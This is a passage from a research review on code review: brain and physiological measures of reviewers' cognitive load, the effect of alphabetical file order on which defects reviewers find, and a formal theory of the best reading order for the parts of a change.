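When researchers record many signals, some may seem to respond by chance. Suppose an experiment compares ten physiological measures between coding with and without AI, in two tasks. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, one of these 20 comparisons would be expected to show a difference even if AI had no effect on load. One or two isolated differences would therefore be weak evidence of an effect.

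### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where the brain is active. The signal peaks about five seconds after the activity begins, so it can't capture the moment when a reviewer notices that two pieces of code don't match.

Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, scanned 17 students while they read twelve short Java programs, the longest of which had 18 lines. The students had a minute to work out what each program would print. To isolate the brain activity specific to understanding code, the researchers also had them look for syntax errors, such as mismatched brackets, in almost identical code, which they could do without understanding it. Five regions, all in the left hemisphere, were more active when the students worked out the output than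 when they looked for syntax errors.

Siegmund and colleagues connect these regions with working memory, attention and language. The students needed working memory to keep track of the values of variables. But a brain region usually has several functions, and two of these five also become active when people divide their attention, read silently or solve problems, so activity there doesn't measure how much someone is remembering.

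The connection with language has not held up well. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) first located the relevant brain systems in each person, then scanned 24 people reading Python and 19 reading ScratchJr, a visual programming language without text. The language system did not respond consistently. The multiple demand system did, but it responds to many kinds of difficult task. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* found that brain activity during code reading also overlaps with activity during logical reasoning. Scans therefore seem to distinguish code from prose better than they distinguish remembering from reasoning.

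Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, used fMRI to test whether 41 measures of code complexity predict programmers' brain activity. Nineteen students worked out the output of 16 Java snippets. To estimate load, the researchers measured activity in the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active when people rest and let their minds wander. This activity drops when people concentrate, and the researchers took a larger drop to mean a higher load.

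The complexity measures explained brain activity only to a limited degree. *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension* (Peitek, 2022) reports the correlations as Kendall's tau, the statistic Baum and colleagues used for memory. Activity in two parts of the network dropped more for longer snippets (0.30 and 0.39) and for snippets with a larger vocabulary of symbols (0.30 and 0.42). Cyclomatic complexity was practically unrelated to the drop. These results give little reason to think that the more complex of the two large jEdit changes put more load on reviewers, even though the changes differed considerably in cyclomatic complexity.

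After the scan, the students sorted the snippets into piles by how complex they found them. Their judgements hardly matched the standard complexity measures, with no correlation above 0.20 for the four main ones. They matched the brain scans better, with a correlation of 0.44 in one part of the default mode network and a higher one in the other. With only 16 snippets, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that asking programmers what they found hard can be more informative than counting lines or branches.

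Peitek and colleagues also conclude that code with a larger vocabulary burdens working memory, while longer code mainly demands attention. This conclusion depends on assigning working memory and attention to particular brain regions, so it has the same weakness as the interpretation of the 2014 study.

A weak signal is ambiguous too. When Peitek reanalysed the 2014 scans, students who rated their knowledge of Java higher showed less activity in the regions used for understanding code, presumably because they found the programs easier. But a student who had stopped trying might also show less activity, so researchers need to know whether people solved the task before interpreting a weak signal as low load.

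### Memory, effort or stress

Ratings agreed fairly well with brain scans in Peitek's experiment but not with response times in White's. This may be partly because Peitek's students saw all the snippets again and compared them directly, while White's students rated how demanding each task was without seeing the others. If so, reviewers might give more useful ratings by ranking several changes than by scoring each one separately.

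None of the measures isolates the load on memory. Wide pupils, a steady heartbeat and slow responses might mean that a reviewer has too much to remember, is reading very carefully or is anxious about a deadline. Gonçalves and colleagues asked about stress separately, but their score combined the demands of the task with the effort people put in.

To help separate the effects of working memory and attention, a study could have reviewers hold a few digits in mind during one review and respond to vibrations during another. If the digits made them miss more delocalized defects and the vibrations did not, this would suggest that they were short of working memory and not just of attention. The two tasks would have to be about equally distracting in other respects, for example by having the same effect on how many local defects reviewers found.

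### Larger changes and agent code

The experiment in India came closest to measuring load while reviewers look for delocalized defects, because it reused the jEdit changes. But participants rated each review as a whole, and the researchers analysed all defects together, so a high score could come from connecting distant pieces of code or from a single complicated method.

Brain scanners can't easily fill this gap. Participants have to lie still and read from a small mirror, so Siegmund and colleagues avoided scrolling and kept all the code on one screen. Peitek's snippets could have at most 30 lines, and Huang's pull requests changed fewer than ten lines in no more than two files. A reviewer in a scanner can therefore usually see everything at once, whereas a large pull request is difficult partly because the reviewer has to remember code that is no longer visible.

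None of these experiments had people review code that an AI agent had written. White's students used AI to understand code that the researchers had prepared, and Huang's "machine" pull requests were written by people. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, did study 465 agent changes, but the reviewers were AI models too. For each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality, the models used 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), apparently because the better code was in smaller files. Human reviewers might also find such code easier, but the researchers didn't test that, and a model's token count doesn't measure how much a person has to remember.

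Eye trackers and wearable sensors are better suited to large changes because reviewers can scroll and open files as usual. An eye tracker could show, for example, that a reviewer reads the call to `columnMoved`, goes back to the definition and then returns to the call. The reviewer may have forgotten the order of the arguments, or may remember it and be checking carefully. An experimenter could distinguish the two by occasionally hiding the code and asking for the order before the reviewer can look back.

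## In what order do reviewers read, and what happens to the last files?

GitHub and most other review tools list the files of a code change alphabetically by path. This keeps files from the same folder together, but doesn't reflect which code calls which or where defects are likely to be. If reviewers read down the list, file names determine which code they see in succession and which files they reach last.

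### Following the list

In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli used review tool logs from a software company with about 20 developers. The logs recorded which files reviewers opened during 292 reviews in the autumn of 2016. In 156 of these reviews (53 per cent), the reviewer started with the first file in the list. Of the 8,254 moves between files, 3,071 (37 per cent) went to the next file in the list.

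The median review covered 11.5 files. A reviewer choosing at random among that many would start with the first file about 9 per cent of the time, so the list clearly influenced the reviewers. But they made an average of 28 moves per review rather than just reading from top to bottom, and in 55 per cent of reviews they opened files outside the change. Baum and colleagues think the programming environment's search and link features helped reviewers find their own way once they had a place to start.

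People who review in a web browser may follow the tool's order more closely. In a survey for the same study, 23 of 106 users of web-based tools said they always continue with the next change the tool shows, compared with one of 24 who review inside a programming environment. Among all 132 respondents to these questions, 73 per cent often or always start with the first change shown, and 66 per cent often or always continue in the tool's order. Experienced reviewers were less likely to say "always".

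For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud during 25 reviews from their own work queues. The changes ranged from two edited lines to more than 34,000. Reviewers typically gathered some context first, then chose a strategy as they went along. They read straight through, divided the code into portions, sorted it by how hard it would be to review, or reviewed only part of the change. Earlier eye-tracking experiments had found mostly linear reading, with a quick scan before a closer look, but such studies often used small changes to unfamiliar systems. The ten reviewers were mostly team leads and others with long experience, so novices may well behave differently.

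### Inferring the order from comments

GitHub's public records show when a reviewer wrote each comment, but not which files the reviewer opened. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) used these times to infer reading order in 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. If a reviewer comments on file A, then C, then B, they call the last comment a step back, and they count a review as out of order if it has even one. They used only one reviewer's comments from the first round of each review, because later comments might respond to earlier ones.

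By this measure, 44.6 per cent of reviews were out of order. The share was over half for reviews with comments on three files, and it kept rising with more files. Some of this rise would occur by chance, because a reviewer who commented once on each file in random order would match alphabetical order half the time with two files, but only one time in six with three.

Among out-of-order reviews with three commented files, 77 per cent began with a file other than the alphabetically first. Random choice would give 80 per cent, since four of the five out-of-order sequences start that way. With ten commented files, the figure was 49 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for random choice. So even the reviewers who departed from the alphabetical list in large reviews mostly followed it, and Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that people fall back on it when there is a lot to read.

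Some of the 10,377 out-of-order reviews followed another order. In 20.6 per cent, comments went strictly from the file with the most edited lines to the file with the fewest. In 17.6 per cent, they went from the file most similar to the pull request's title and description to the least similar, as measured with a language model. In 29 per cent of the 4,059 out-of-order reviews of changes with both tests and production code, all the commented test files came first.

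Many of these matches may be accidental. When a reviewer comments on two files in reverse alphabetical order, the larger edit will come first about half the time by chance. Most matches with the largest-first order did come from reviews with few commented files, and the share fell steeply as the number of files grew. Bouraffa and colleagues did not calculate how many matches chance would produce.

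Out-of-order reviewers commented on an average of 42.1 per cent of the changed files, compared with 39.0 per cent for those who kept to alphabetical order. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that tools should therefore support departures from the default order. But a reviewer who comments on more files also has more chances to go back to an earlier one. In a ten-file pull request, someone who comments on six files (60 per cent) has many more ways to break the sequence than someone who comments on two (20 per cent). Reviewers could therefore be labelled out-of-order because they commented on more files, even if reading order had no effect on thoroughness.

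Comments are also an imperfect record of reading order. A reviewer might read everything in the listed order and write comments on a second pass, starting with the most serious problem. Bouraffa and colleagues think this is rare in demanding reviews because it takes extra effort. But the eye-tracking results and the large number of moves in the company logs suggest it may be fairly common.

### Fewer comments further down

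If many reviewers start at the top, files near the bottom may get less attention. The influence of a file's place in the list is called the position effect. The main evidence comes from *First Come First Served*, which analyzed 138 open-source Java projects and included an experiment.

The researchers collected 219,476 pull requests, of which 26,685 had received a review comment from a person rather than a bot. They focused on pull requests with two to ten files. Files further down the list received fewer comments, with a rank correlation of −0.203. The correlation was −0.152 for comments on the first version of the code alone.

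A file might also get few comments because its edit is small or because it contains tests, which tend to come late in the alphabet. The researchers therefore fitted a hurdle model, which estimates whether a file gets any comments and, if so, how many. The model accounted for the lines added and deleted, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Its estimates imply that the last file in a five-file pull request has about 24 per cent lower odds of receiving a comment than an otherwise similar first file, or 16 per cent lower if only the first version counts.

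Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found a weaker correlation of −0.121 in 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming environment. The reviewed changes were larger, averaging 15 files, of which fewer than two received comments.

They then asked whether another order would have put the commented files nearer the top. One of their measures, the reciprocal rank, is one divided by the position of the first commented file, so a list scores 1 if that file is at the top and 0.5 if it is second. The average was 0.537 for the alphabetical order and would have been 0.491 for a random one. Sorting the files by the number of edited lines, largest first, would have raised it slightly to 0.560. The gain was bigger for Kotlin files (from 0.448 to 0.538) and negligible for Java.

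This comparison can't show that reviewers would find more defects if tools listed the largest edits first. Bagirov and colleagues count every file with a comment as problematic, and reviewers tend to write more comments on files with more edited lines. That favors largest-first order, although alphabetical order also had an advantage because the reviewers had seen the files that way. The most relevant test used 235 reviews in which reviewers overlooked a file at first and commented on it only in a later round. Largest-first order did no better in that test (0.370 compared with 0.364).

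### A defect in the first or the last file

Comment counts can't show whether reviewers overlook defects in late files or whether those files just have fewer. *First Come First Served* reports an experiment with a purpose-written change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, with one defect planted in the first file and one in the last. About half the participants saw the two defective files in swapped positions. The researchers renamed the files so that the list was alphabetical for everyone. The analysis covered 106 people, most of them software developers.

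One defect was a corner case. According to a method's documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10 per cent discount, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing `break` in a list of shipping rates, which made the program continue from the British rate into the default case and double the cost.

| Defect found by | File shown first | File shown last |
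|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The study reports that participants had 64 per cent lower odds of finding the corner case when its file came last rather than first. The odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it, which was 34 to 22 (1.55) for the first position and 18 to 32 (0.56) for the last. The probability of finding the defect fell less sharply, from 61 to 36 per cent, a drop of 25 percentage points or 41 per cent in relative terms.

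Later papers have confused the two. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, write that developers were 64 per cent less likely to detect defects in the last file. Elsewhere in that paper, and in their study of pull request records, they write that bugs in the first file were 64 per cent more likely to be detected. The correct figure for that comparison is 69 per cent (61 / 36 = 1.69). Neither version mentions that the result applies to only one of the two defects.

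For the missing `break`, the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.35). The gap between this effect and the one for the corner case could also be chance, so we can't conclude that position matters for only one kind of defect. The estimate for the corner case is also imprecise. The odds of finding that defect were 2.75 times as high in the first position, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.25 to 6.

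The review tool also recorded what was on the screen. The first file was visible for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time on the first file working out what the change was for.

### What developers say about the order

Most participants did not think a file's position had affected them. For the corner case, 73 per cent said position made no difference to whether they found the defect. People may be poor judges of this, which matters when interpreting surveys about file order.

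The largest such survey is *Breaking the Alphabet*, with 1,355 respondents from 67 countries. Rahman and colleagues recruited them mainly by contacting contributors to 182 open-source projects, so developers with strong opinions about review tools may have been more likely to answer. About 42 per cent said they usually review files in alphabetical order. The others mostly start with the files they consider most important or group related files.

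Of the 1,069 people who answered the question, 109 (10.2 per cent) considered alphabetical order optimal, 53.9 per cent considered it suboptimal and 35.9 per cent were neutral. People who follow the order liked it no better than people who don't. Many of its defenders valued always knowing where to find a file.

Rahman and colleagues also asked reviewers whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Only about 8 per cent said yes, and about 56 per cent said maybe. The paper combines the two when it reports that 63.9 per cent expressed concern or uncertainty about missing bugs. "Maybe" is a reasonable answer, since reviewers seldom learn which bugs they missed or why.

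According to the paper's abstract, 57.6 per cent of respondents find that alphabetical order increases context switching and contributes to fatigue. In the results, however, 57.6 per cent is the share who use some other reading order. The written answers include many complaints about fatigue and losing the thread, but they don't support that percentage.

### Later bug fixes

Rahman and colleagues searched pull request records for signs that reviewers had missed defects in late files. They collected 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 projects and followed each file to the next pull request that changed it. If a bug-fixing commit in that pull request touched the file, they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug. They identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for six words, including "bug", "fix" and "error".

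Of the files in first position, 56.7 per cent later had a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of those in thirtieth position. The relationship between position and later bug fixes is very weak. Files with a later bug fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others, a difference of 0.044 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If you picked one file from each group at random, the one with the later bug fix would be further down its list about 51 per cent of the time. With more than 750,000 files, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

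The label is questionable, as it marks 57 per cent of the files as buggy. If a pull request adds a correct method to a file and the next one repairs a five-year-old fault elsewhere in the same file, the procedure would count the first review as a failure. Two evaluators checked 384 commits and confirmed that the keywords identify bug-fixing commits well, but this does not show that the bug was in the code under review. The percentages also cover only files that somebody changed again, so they don't mean that reviewers miss bugs in more than half of all files. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the label is a proxy and does not establish where a defect came from.

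Position is also mixed up with size, because only a pull request with at least 30 files has a thirtieth position. Suppose the later-bug rate is 55 per cent throughout every ten-file pull request and 61 per cent throughout every 30-file one. With equal numbers of each, positions 1 to 10 would show a rate of 58 per cent and positions 11 to 30 a rate of 61 per cent, even though position makes no difference within any pull request. The study does report rates above 59 per cent for pull requests with more than 20 files. To separate the effects of position and size, the researchers would have to compare files within the same pull request or among pull requests of the same size.

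A file's place in alphabetical order also depends on what kind of file it is. Many Java projects keep production code in `src/main` and tests in `src/test`, so the tests come later. Developers who fix a bug often add a test for it, and the label then marks the test file as buggy because a bug-fixing commit changed it. Rahman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis using only program code, but they selected that code by file extension, which doesn't separate Java tests from the code they test. They also did not control for file complexity or how often developers changed the files.

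The results for size are harder to explain. The later-bug rate was above 60 per cent for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35.1 per cent at exactly ten files and was above 59 per cent again for the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them, with about ten files as a good balance, though they don't recommend ten as a target. That might explain a gentle curve, but a drop to more than 20 points below the overall rate looks more like a peculiarity of the data, such as a project that routinely edits the same ten files. The controlled comparison in the jEdit experiment gives better evidence on size.

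Rahman and colleagues also modelled which files receive comments. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7 per cent lower odds that any given file received one. Over nine additional files, this compounds to 56 per cent lower odds (0.913⁹ = 0.44). Reviewers probably spread their attention more thinly in large changes, but these changes may also contain more routine edits that need no comment. The model includes the size of the pull request but not the position of the file, so it can't show whether the last files are the least likely to receive comments.

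Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more review comments than the others. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" because files with more comments did not have fewer later bugs. Difficult code could explain this just as well, since it attracts more comments during review and needs more fixes afterwards. The comments might still have reduced the number of fixes it needed.

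### Fading attention or full memory?

The experiment with the swapped files is much better evidence for a position effect than the records of later bug fixes. The effect may occur because the first files use up working memory. *First Come First Served* offers another explanation, that attention fades as people work through a list.

The corner case fits fading attention better than strained memory. Its documentation and the faulty condition were a few lines apart in the same method, so reviewers did not need to remember anything from the other four files. The researchers also made sure that no calls linked the first file to the last. One participant who missed the defect admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough. Participants also had the last file on screen for less time than the first. Reviewers who were trying just as hard but struggling to remember would probably have reread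 the last file and kept it on screen longer.

The jEdit experiment also supports this, since participants missed more local defects in their last review but not more delocalized ones. The corner case is also a defect that reviewers can find just by reading carefully.

The researchers suggest that the corner case may have put more load on working memory than the missing `break`, a pattern many programmers recognise. Finding the corner case did require comparing two statements. But if that comparison was equally hard in both positions, its difficulty alone can't explain why people did worse at the end. Something must also have changed during the review, and the experiment measured neither memory nor attention.

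Memory may matter more for the choice of reading order. A reviewer who doesn't follow the listed order has to remember which files remain and which to read next. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, one respondent described keeping the next three to six files of a personal order in mind, and another found it hard to keep track of what was finished when not reading in sequence. This could be why reviewers return to alphabetical order in large changes even though few of them like it.

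The last position could even help reviewers find delocalized defects. A reviewer who reaches a call in the last file has already seen its definition and can compare the two, if they still remember the definition. An experiment that tests memory by varying the distance between a call and its definition could also vary whether the pair appears early or late in the list of files. If attention fades, reviewers should miss more of the late pairs at every distance.

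## What would the best reading order be?

A reviewer can read a change with three parts in six orders. The file-operations change in the jEdit experiment has 15 parts, and a reviewer can read them in about 1.3 trillion orders. Baum and colleagues call each order a tour. In the study where they logged how reviewers move between files, they also tried to work out what makes one tour better than another. They arrived at six principles and turned them into a formal theory that can compare two tours. The main idea is that related parts belong together.

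### Sorting diffs on paper

Baum and colleagues began by interviewing 12 developers with two to 23 years of experience. They printed each part of a real code change on a separate sheet, shuffled the sheets and asked each developer to sort them into the best order for review while thinking aloud. The changes had seven to ten parts, mostly in Java. The researchers labelled the sheets with random words, since numbers might have suggested an order. Afterwards, the interviewer asked each developer to explain their order, then showed them a different one and asked why theirs was better.

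The researchers looked for patterns in the transcripts and the sorted sheets, then checked their ideas in an online survey. They invited 3,020 developers and got 201 valid responses. The survey described changes abstractly, using colours as names. In one question, "blue" was a method that used data from "green", and "purple" was a method in the same package with no further connection to either. Respondents put the colours in their preferred order and then chose between ready-made orders.

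Baum and colleagues also used earlier research, much of it on ordinary reading. For example, people take longer to read a text with scrambled paragraphs, and remember it less well if their time is limited. In a study of reviewers checking design diagrams, switching frequently between related parts seemed to be the most effective strategy.

Interviews and surveys like these show which orders developers think would help them. Baum and colleagues assumed that experienced developers are mostly right about this, and that findings about prose also apply to code. They considered both assumptions acceptable for developing a theory, as long as the theory was tested later. The interviews also covered little code, because 10 of the 12 developers sorted the same change, from a system they did not know. The transcripts and raw survey answers are public in *Online material for "On the Optimal Order of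 Reading Source Code Changes for Review"* (2017).

### Six principles

1. Keep related parts as close together as possible. Reviewers then switch context less often and can compare neighbouring parts for inconsistencies. Of 123 survey respondents, 102 preferred the order that did this, 14 preferred the other one and seven had no preference. For another change, 102 of 108 people put the related parts together when they made their own order.
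2. Provide information before the reviewer needs it. One interviewee could not tell whether some code was correct without knowing whether an attribute was required or optional. The survey had no question designed to test this principle, but Baum and colleagues see support for it in respondents' preference for reading a called method before its callers.
3. When closeness and direction conflict, choose closeness. A reviewer who reads a call before the definition has to assume what the method does, but can soon check the assumption if the definition comes next. Of the 108 respondents with a preference, 82 (76 per cent) put closeness before direction.
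4. Treat a closely related group as a single part when arranging the rest. This fits the way people combine items into chunks. No interviewee stated this principle, but the researchers needed it to explain some of the orders that interviewees made. In two survey questions, 70 and 76 per cent of respondents chose the tour that followed it.
5. Two parts are closest when both are visible on the screen. The reviewer can then compare them with the least possible load. The evidence consists of comments from participants, one of whom wanted to see all five related changes at once.
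6. Use rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible. A seemingly arbitrary order breaks the reviewer's train of thought, whereas visible groups help the reviewer divide a large change into manageable pieces. Of 130 respondents, 112 rated a tour with no sensible rule among the worst.

The survey used the coloured methods to test whether people prefer closeness or direction when the two conflict. Respondents could choose the order green, purple, blue, which puts the source of the data first but places an unrelated method between the related pair. The other option was blue, green, purple, which keeps the pair together but in the wrong direction. Of the 69 people with a preference, 57 chose to keep the pair together. Other respondents saw a version in which one part declared an attribute and another used it, and only 25 of 39 chose closeness. Direction may therefore matter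 more for declarations, though the groups were small.

For the swapped arguments in the jEdit column change, closeness seems more important than order. If the call and the definition are side by side, a reviewer can compare them in either direction.

### What makes parts related

The interviewees mentioned eight kinds of relation. One part may supply data to another (data flow), call it (call flow), inherit from it (class hierarchy) or declare something the other uses. Parts may also be similar, follow each other in the same file, depend on each other logically or belong together because of how the author developed the change. Baum and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete.

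Most of these relations have a direction. Most people would read a declaration before its use, whereas similarity works both ways. Some relations are also a matter of degree. Two methods can be nearly identical or only slightly alike, whereas one method either calls another or doesn't.

A rule based only on calls would leave much of a typical change unsorted. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) drew call graphs, which map the calls between functions, for 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects. In the median pull request, only 30 per cent of the changed functions had a call connection to another changed function, so a tool would need some other relation to place the remaining 70 per cent.

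When one edited function calls another, a list of files often separates them. Gyawali and colleagues picked 15 well-connected pull requests and judged, for each call, whether a reviewer needs to read the called function to understand the caller. They judged this necessary for 110 calls, and in 58 of those the called function was in a different file. Only one researcher made these judgements, and a reviewer who knew the project might need to read fewer functions.

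### Callers first or callees first

Participants disagreed most about calls. Many of the interviewees wanted to read the caller first and then the method it calls (the callee), which takes the reader from the general purpose to the details. The survey respondents clearly preferred the opposite. They rated four tours of a change in which four methods called a fifth:

| Tour | Rated among the best | Rated among the worst |
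|---|---|---|
| Callee first | 111 | 16 |
| Callers first, breadth-first | 35 | 61 |
| Callers first, depth-first | 34 | 67 |
| No sensible rule | 10 | 112 |

In a breadth-first tour, the reviewer reads all the callers before reading what they call, and in a depth-first tour the reviewer follows each call immediately. The columns add up to more than the 130 respondents because people could give several tours the same rating.

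The example may have favoured reading the callee first. With one callee and four callers, a reviewer who starts with the callee is prepared for all four callers. If one method called four others, a reviewer who started with the callees would read all four before finding out what they were for. Also, the interviewees sorted real code, so they may have felt more need for an overview than the survey respondents, who worked with coloured names.

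Both groups could claim to follow the principle of giving reviewers information before they need it. The callee shows what a method requires and returns, while the caller shows why the method exists and how the program uses it. Baum and colleagues conclude that there is probably no general rule for calls.

Other researchers also differ on whether callers or callees should come first. Dunsmore's systematic technique mostly put callees first. But Geffen and Maoz found in *On method ordering* that open-source developers often put a called method after its caller in their Java classes, and Baum and colleagues count this as a point in favour of callers first. Gyawali and colleagues also chose callers first. Their tool starts with each edited function that no other edited function calls, then shows the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on.

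### Comparing tours formally

To make the principles precise enough for software, Baum and colleagues represent a code change as a part graph. Each change part is a point, and each relation is an arrow between two points, labelled with its type and a name, such as "call, columnMoved". A relation without a direction becomes two arrows.

The next step in the theory is to find star patterns in the graph. A star consists of a core part and all the parts connected to it by the same relation, such as a method and all its callers. A tour contains a match for a star if it lists all the star's parts consecutively. Each match gets a rating that reflects the reviewer's preferred direction. For someone who likes to read callees first, the rating is 1 if the core comes first and 0 otherwise. A different reviewer could have a different rating rule or different stars.

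The matches in a tour *t* form its match set, *M*(*t*). Tour *t*₁ is at least as good as tour *t*₂, written *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂, in either of two cases:

- *M*(*t*₁) ⊃ *M*(*t*₂), meaning that *t*₁ has all the matches of *t*₂ and at least one more.
- *M*(*t*₁) = *M*(*t*₂), and every match has at least as high a rating in *t*₁ as in *t*₂.

Ratings count only when the match sets are equal, so direction can never outweigh closeness.

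Chunking requires one more step, called shrinking. Whenever a tour contains a match, the procedure replaces the matched parts with a single composite part that inherits their relations to the rest of the change. It then searches the shortened tour for more matches, adds them to the match set, and repeats until it finds no more.

The theory predicts that if *t*₁ ≥ *t*₂, then other things being equal, reviewers who follow *t*₁ will be at least as effective and efficient as those who follow *t*₂. It also predicts that for some pairs of tours, the better one will lead to strictly higher efficiency. It makes no such prediction for effectiveness, so it could be right even if a better order saved reviewers time without helping them find a larger share of the defects.

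### A worked example

Suppose a developer changes a field called `timeout` from seconds to milliseconds. The change has four parts. D declares the field, U1 and U2 are edited methods that use it, and X corrects the spelling in unrelated help text. If U2 still treats the value as seconds, the reviewer has to compare U2 with D to notice the defect.

The part graph contains one star, with D as its core and U1 and U2 attached. We assume the reviewer prefers to see a declaration before its uses.

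| Tour | Match for the star | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| D-U1-U2-X | Yes | 1 |
| U1-D-U2-X | Yes | 0 |
| D-X-U1-U2 | No | none |

D-U1-U2-X is the best of the three. It has the same match as U1-D-U2-X but a higher rating, because the declaration comes first. D-X-U1-U2 is the worst. It also starts with the declaration, but the help text separates the declaration from the uses, so the match set is empty. Of the 24 possible tours, four are as good as the first in the table, eight are like the second and 12 are like the third.

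The ranking of the last two depends on putting closeness before direction, and the survey supported that principle least for this kind of relation. A reviewer who reads U1 without knowing that the unit has changed might accept it and never return to it.

Adding T, a test that calls U1, creates a second star with U1 as its core and T attached to it. Two possible tours are D-U1-U2-T-X and D-U1-U2-X-T. T is not next to U1 in either tour, so at first each has only the match for the declaration and its uses. Shrinking replaces D, U1 and U2 with a composite part, C, and T's call to U1 becomes a relation to C. The tours become C-T-X and C-X-T. T is next to C only in the first, which adds a second match, so D-U1-U2-T-X is better. In this order, the reviewer reads the test straight after the group it belongs to, even though U2 comes between the test and the method it calls.

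D-U2-U1-T-X is better still because it keeps the first group together and also puts the test directly after U1. Its match set contains all the matches of D-U1-U2-T-X and more.

The theory can't rank every pair of tours. D-U1-T-U2-X places the test right after U1 but separates U2 from D and U1. Shrinking U1 and T into a composite part brings the declaration and its uses together again, but this is a different match from the one in D-U1-U2-T-X. Neither match set contains the other, so the theory doesn't predict which tour is better.

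The theory's prediction is less clear when two tours have the same matches and ratings, such as D-U1-U2-X and X-D-U1-U2. Baum and colleagues call one such pair incomparable in their report on the jEdit experiment. But by the formal definition, each tour is at least as good as the other, so reviewers should do equally well with both. Treating them as incomparable seems safer, because if attention fades during a review, it could matter whether the help text comes first or last.

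### What the theory leaves out

In the theory, the match is lost once an unrelated part interrupts a group, whether there is one such part or 20. Baum and colleagues base this on a survey question in which 85 of 113 respondents gave a low rating to a tour with one unrelated part in between, and 82 gave a low rating to a tour with two. That is a reason to treat one and two unrelated parts alike, but not one and 20. If interference causes forgetting, a longer gap should usually do more harm.

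The strength of a relation makes no difference either. Two almost identical methods count the same as two that are only somewhat alike, and a call counts the same as inheritance. When a part belongs to two stars and can't be next to both, the theory often can't rank the tours. Baum and colleagues lacked the data to decide which relations matter more, so they preferred to make no prediction in these cases.

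They also left out the importance of each part. Some interviewees used importance as a main criterion, while others ignored it. Baum and colleagues propose removing clearly unimportant parts from the review and ordering the rest to be easy to understand.

A tour contains only edited code, so even with the best order, a reviewer following it won't see an unedited line like the one that explained the `NCHNGE` counter. For some delocalized defects, this is the most important limitation. Baum and colleagues suggest that future tours could include unchanged code or return to code the reviewer has already seen. Gyawali and colleagues' tool returns to code by listing a function again in every group that calls it.

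### Can an order be too easy to follow?

The case for a good order assumes that reviewers do better when they have to do less work to connect the parts. Baum and colleagues mention research on learning from texts that points the other way. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave students texts that differed in coherence. According to the summary in Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), everyone recalled more from the coherent version, but students who already knew a lot about the subject did better on a test of deeper understanding after reading a less coherent one. McNamara and colleagues attribute this to these students having to fill the gaps themselves, which made them think harder about the material.

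Similarly, in code review, a maintainer who has to work out how two methods fit together may understand them better than one who follows a convenient tour, whereas a newcomer may never make the connection. Dunsmore's students also seemed to benefit from reading more actively when they had to write specifications. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a supposedly optimal tour could make reviewers passive and less effective.

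The comparison is limited because the less coherent texts left out explanations of how ideas were connected, which differs from presenting the ideas in a poor order. The students were also learning a subject, while a reviewer is looking for mistakes and may stop when the work becomes tedious. Even for texts, later results have been mixed. *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* reports preliminary analyses in which prior knowledge had a strong effect on comprehension but the coherence of the text had no overall effect. Coherence could still have helped some readers and hindered others, so an experiment on reading order should record how well each reviewer knows the code.

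### Starting with size, risk or the author's choice

Several rival proposals start with the files that seem to need the most attention, regardless of how those files are connected. The simplest is to list the files with the most added and deleted lines first. Bagirov and colleagues tried this rule on past reviews. A tool can apply it without analysing the code, but a small edit can have large consequences. In the `timeout` example, the declaration may be the smallest edit, so the reviewer would reach it last.

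Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, use machine learning to predict which files will attract comments, which need review and which are "hot-spots". Reviewers would still have to look at the rest of the change, but Olewicki and colleagues expect them to notice the most critical parts earlier. Putting these parts first makes sense if attention fades towards the end of a list. However, ranking files individually can put a risky call at the top and the harmless-looking definition that contradicts it at the bottom.

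Bouraffa and colleagues list other rules from the literature, such as starting with the tests, with a natural entry point like the user interface, or with the class whose change made the other edits necessary. Many of Baum's interviewees wanted an overview first, perhaps from a test that shows how the new code is used. Some would then go to something easy or to an entry point, and others to the most important parts, new code or anything that didn't seem to fit. Some also saved a test for the end, to put everything together.

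The author could also choose the order. Authors know how the pieces fit together, and 32 of 167 respondents in Baum's survey said they often or always review with the author, who can then guide them through the code. But an author who has overlooked the connection between two parts has no reason to put them next to each other, and delocalized defects often arise from such oversights.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers mostly asked for orders based on how changes relate to each other or how important they are. The researchers counted 489 requests for sorting by dependency, 452 for grouping by module or purpose and 405 for putting critical changes first. Only 20 requests concerned the size of the edits, and those respondents disagreed about whether small or large ones should come first. Nineteen requests were for letting the author decide, and eight were for following the order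 of the commits.

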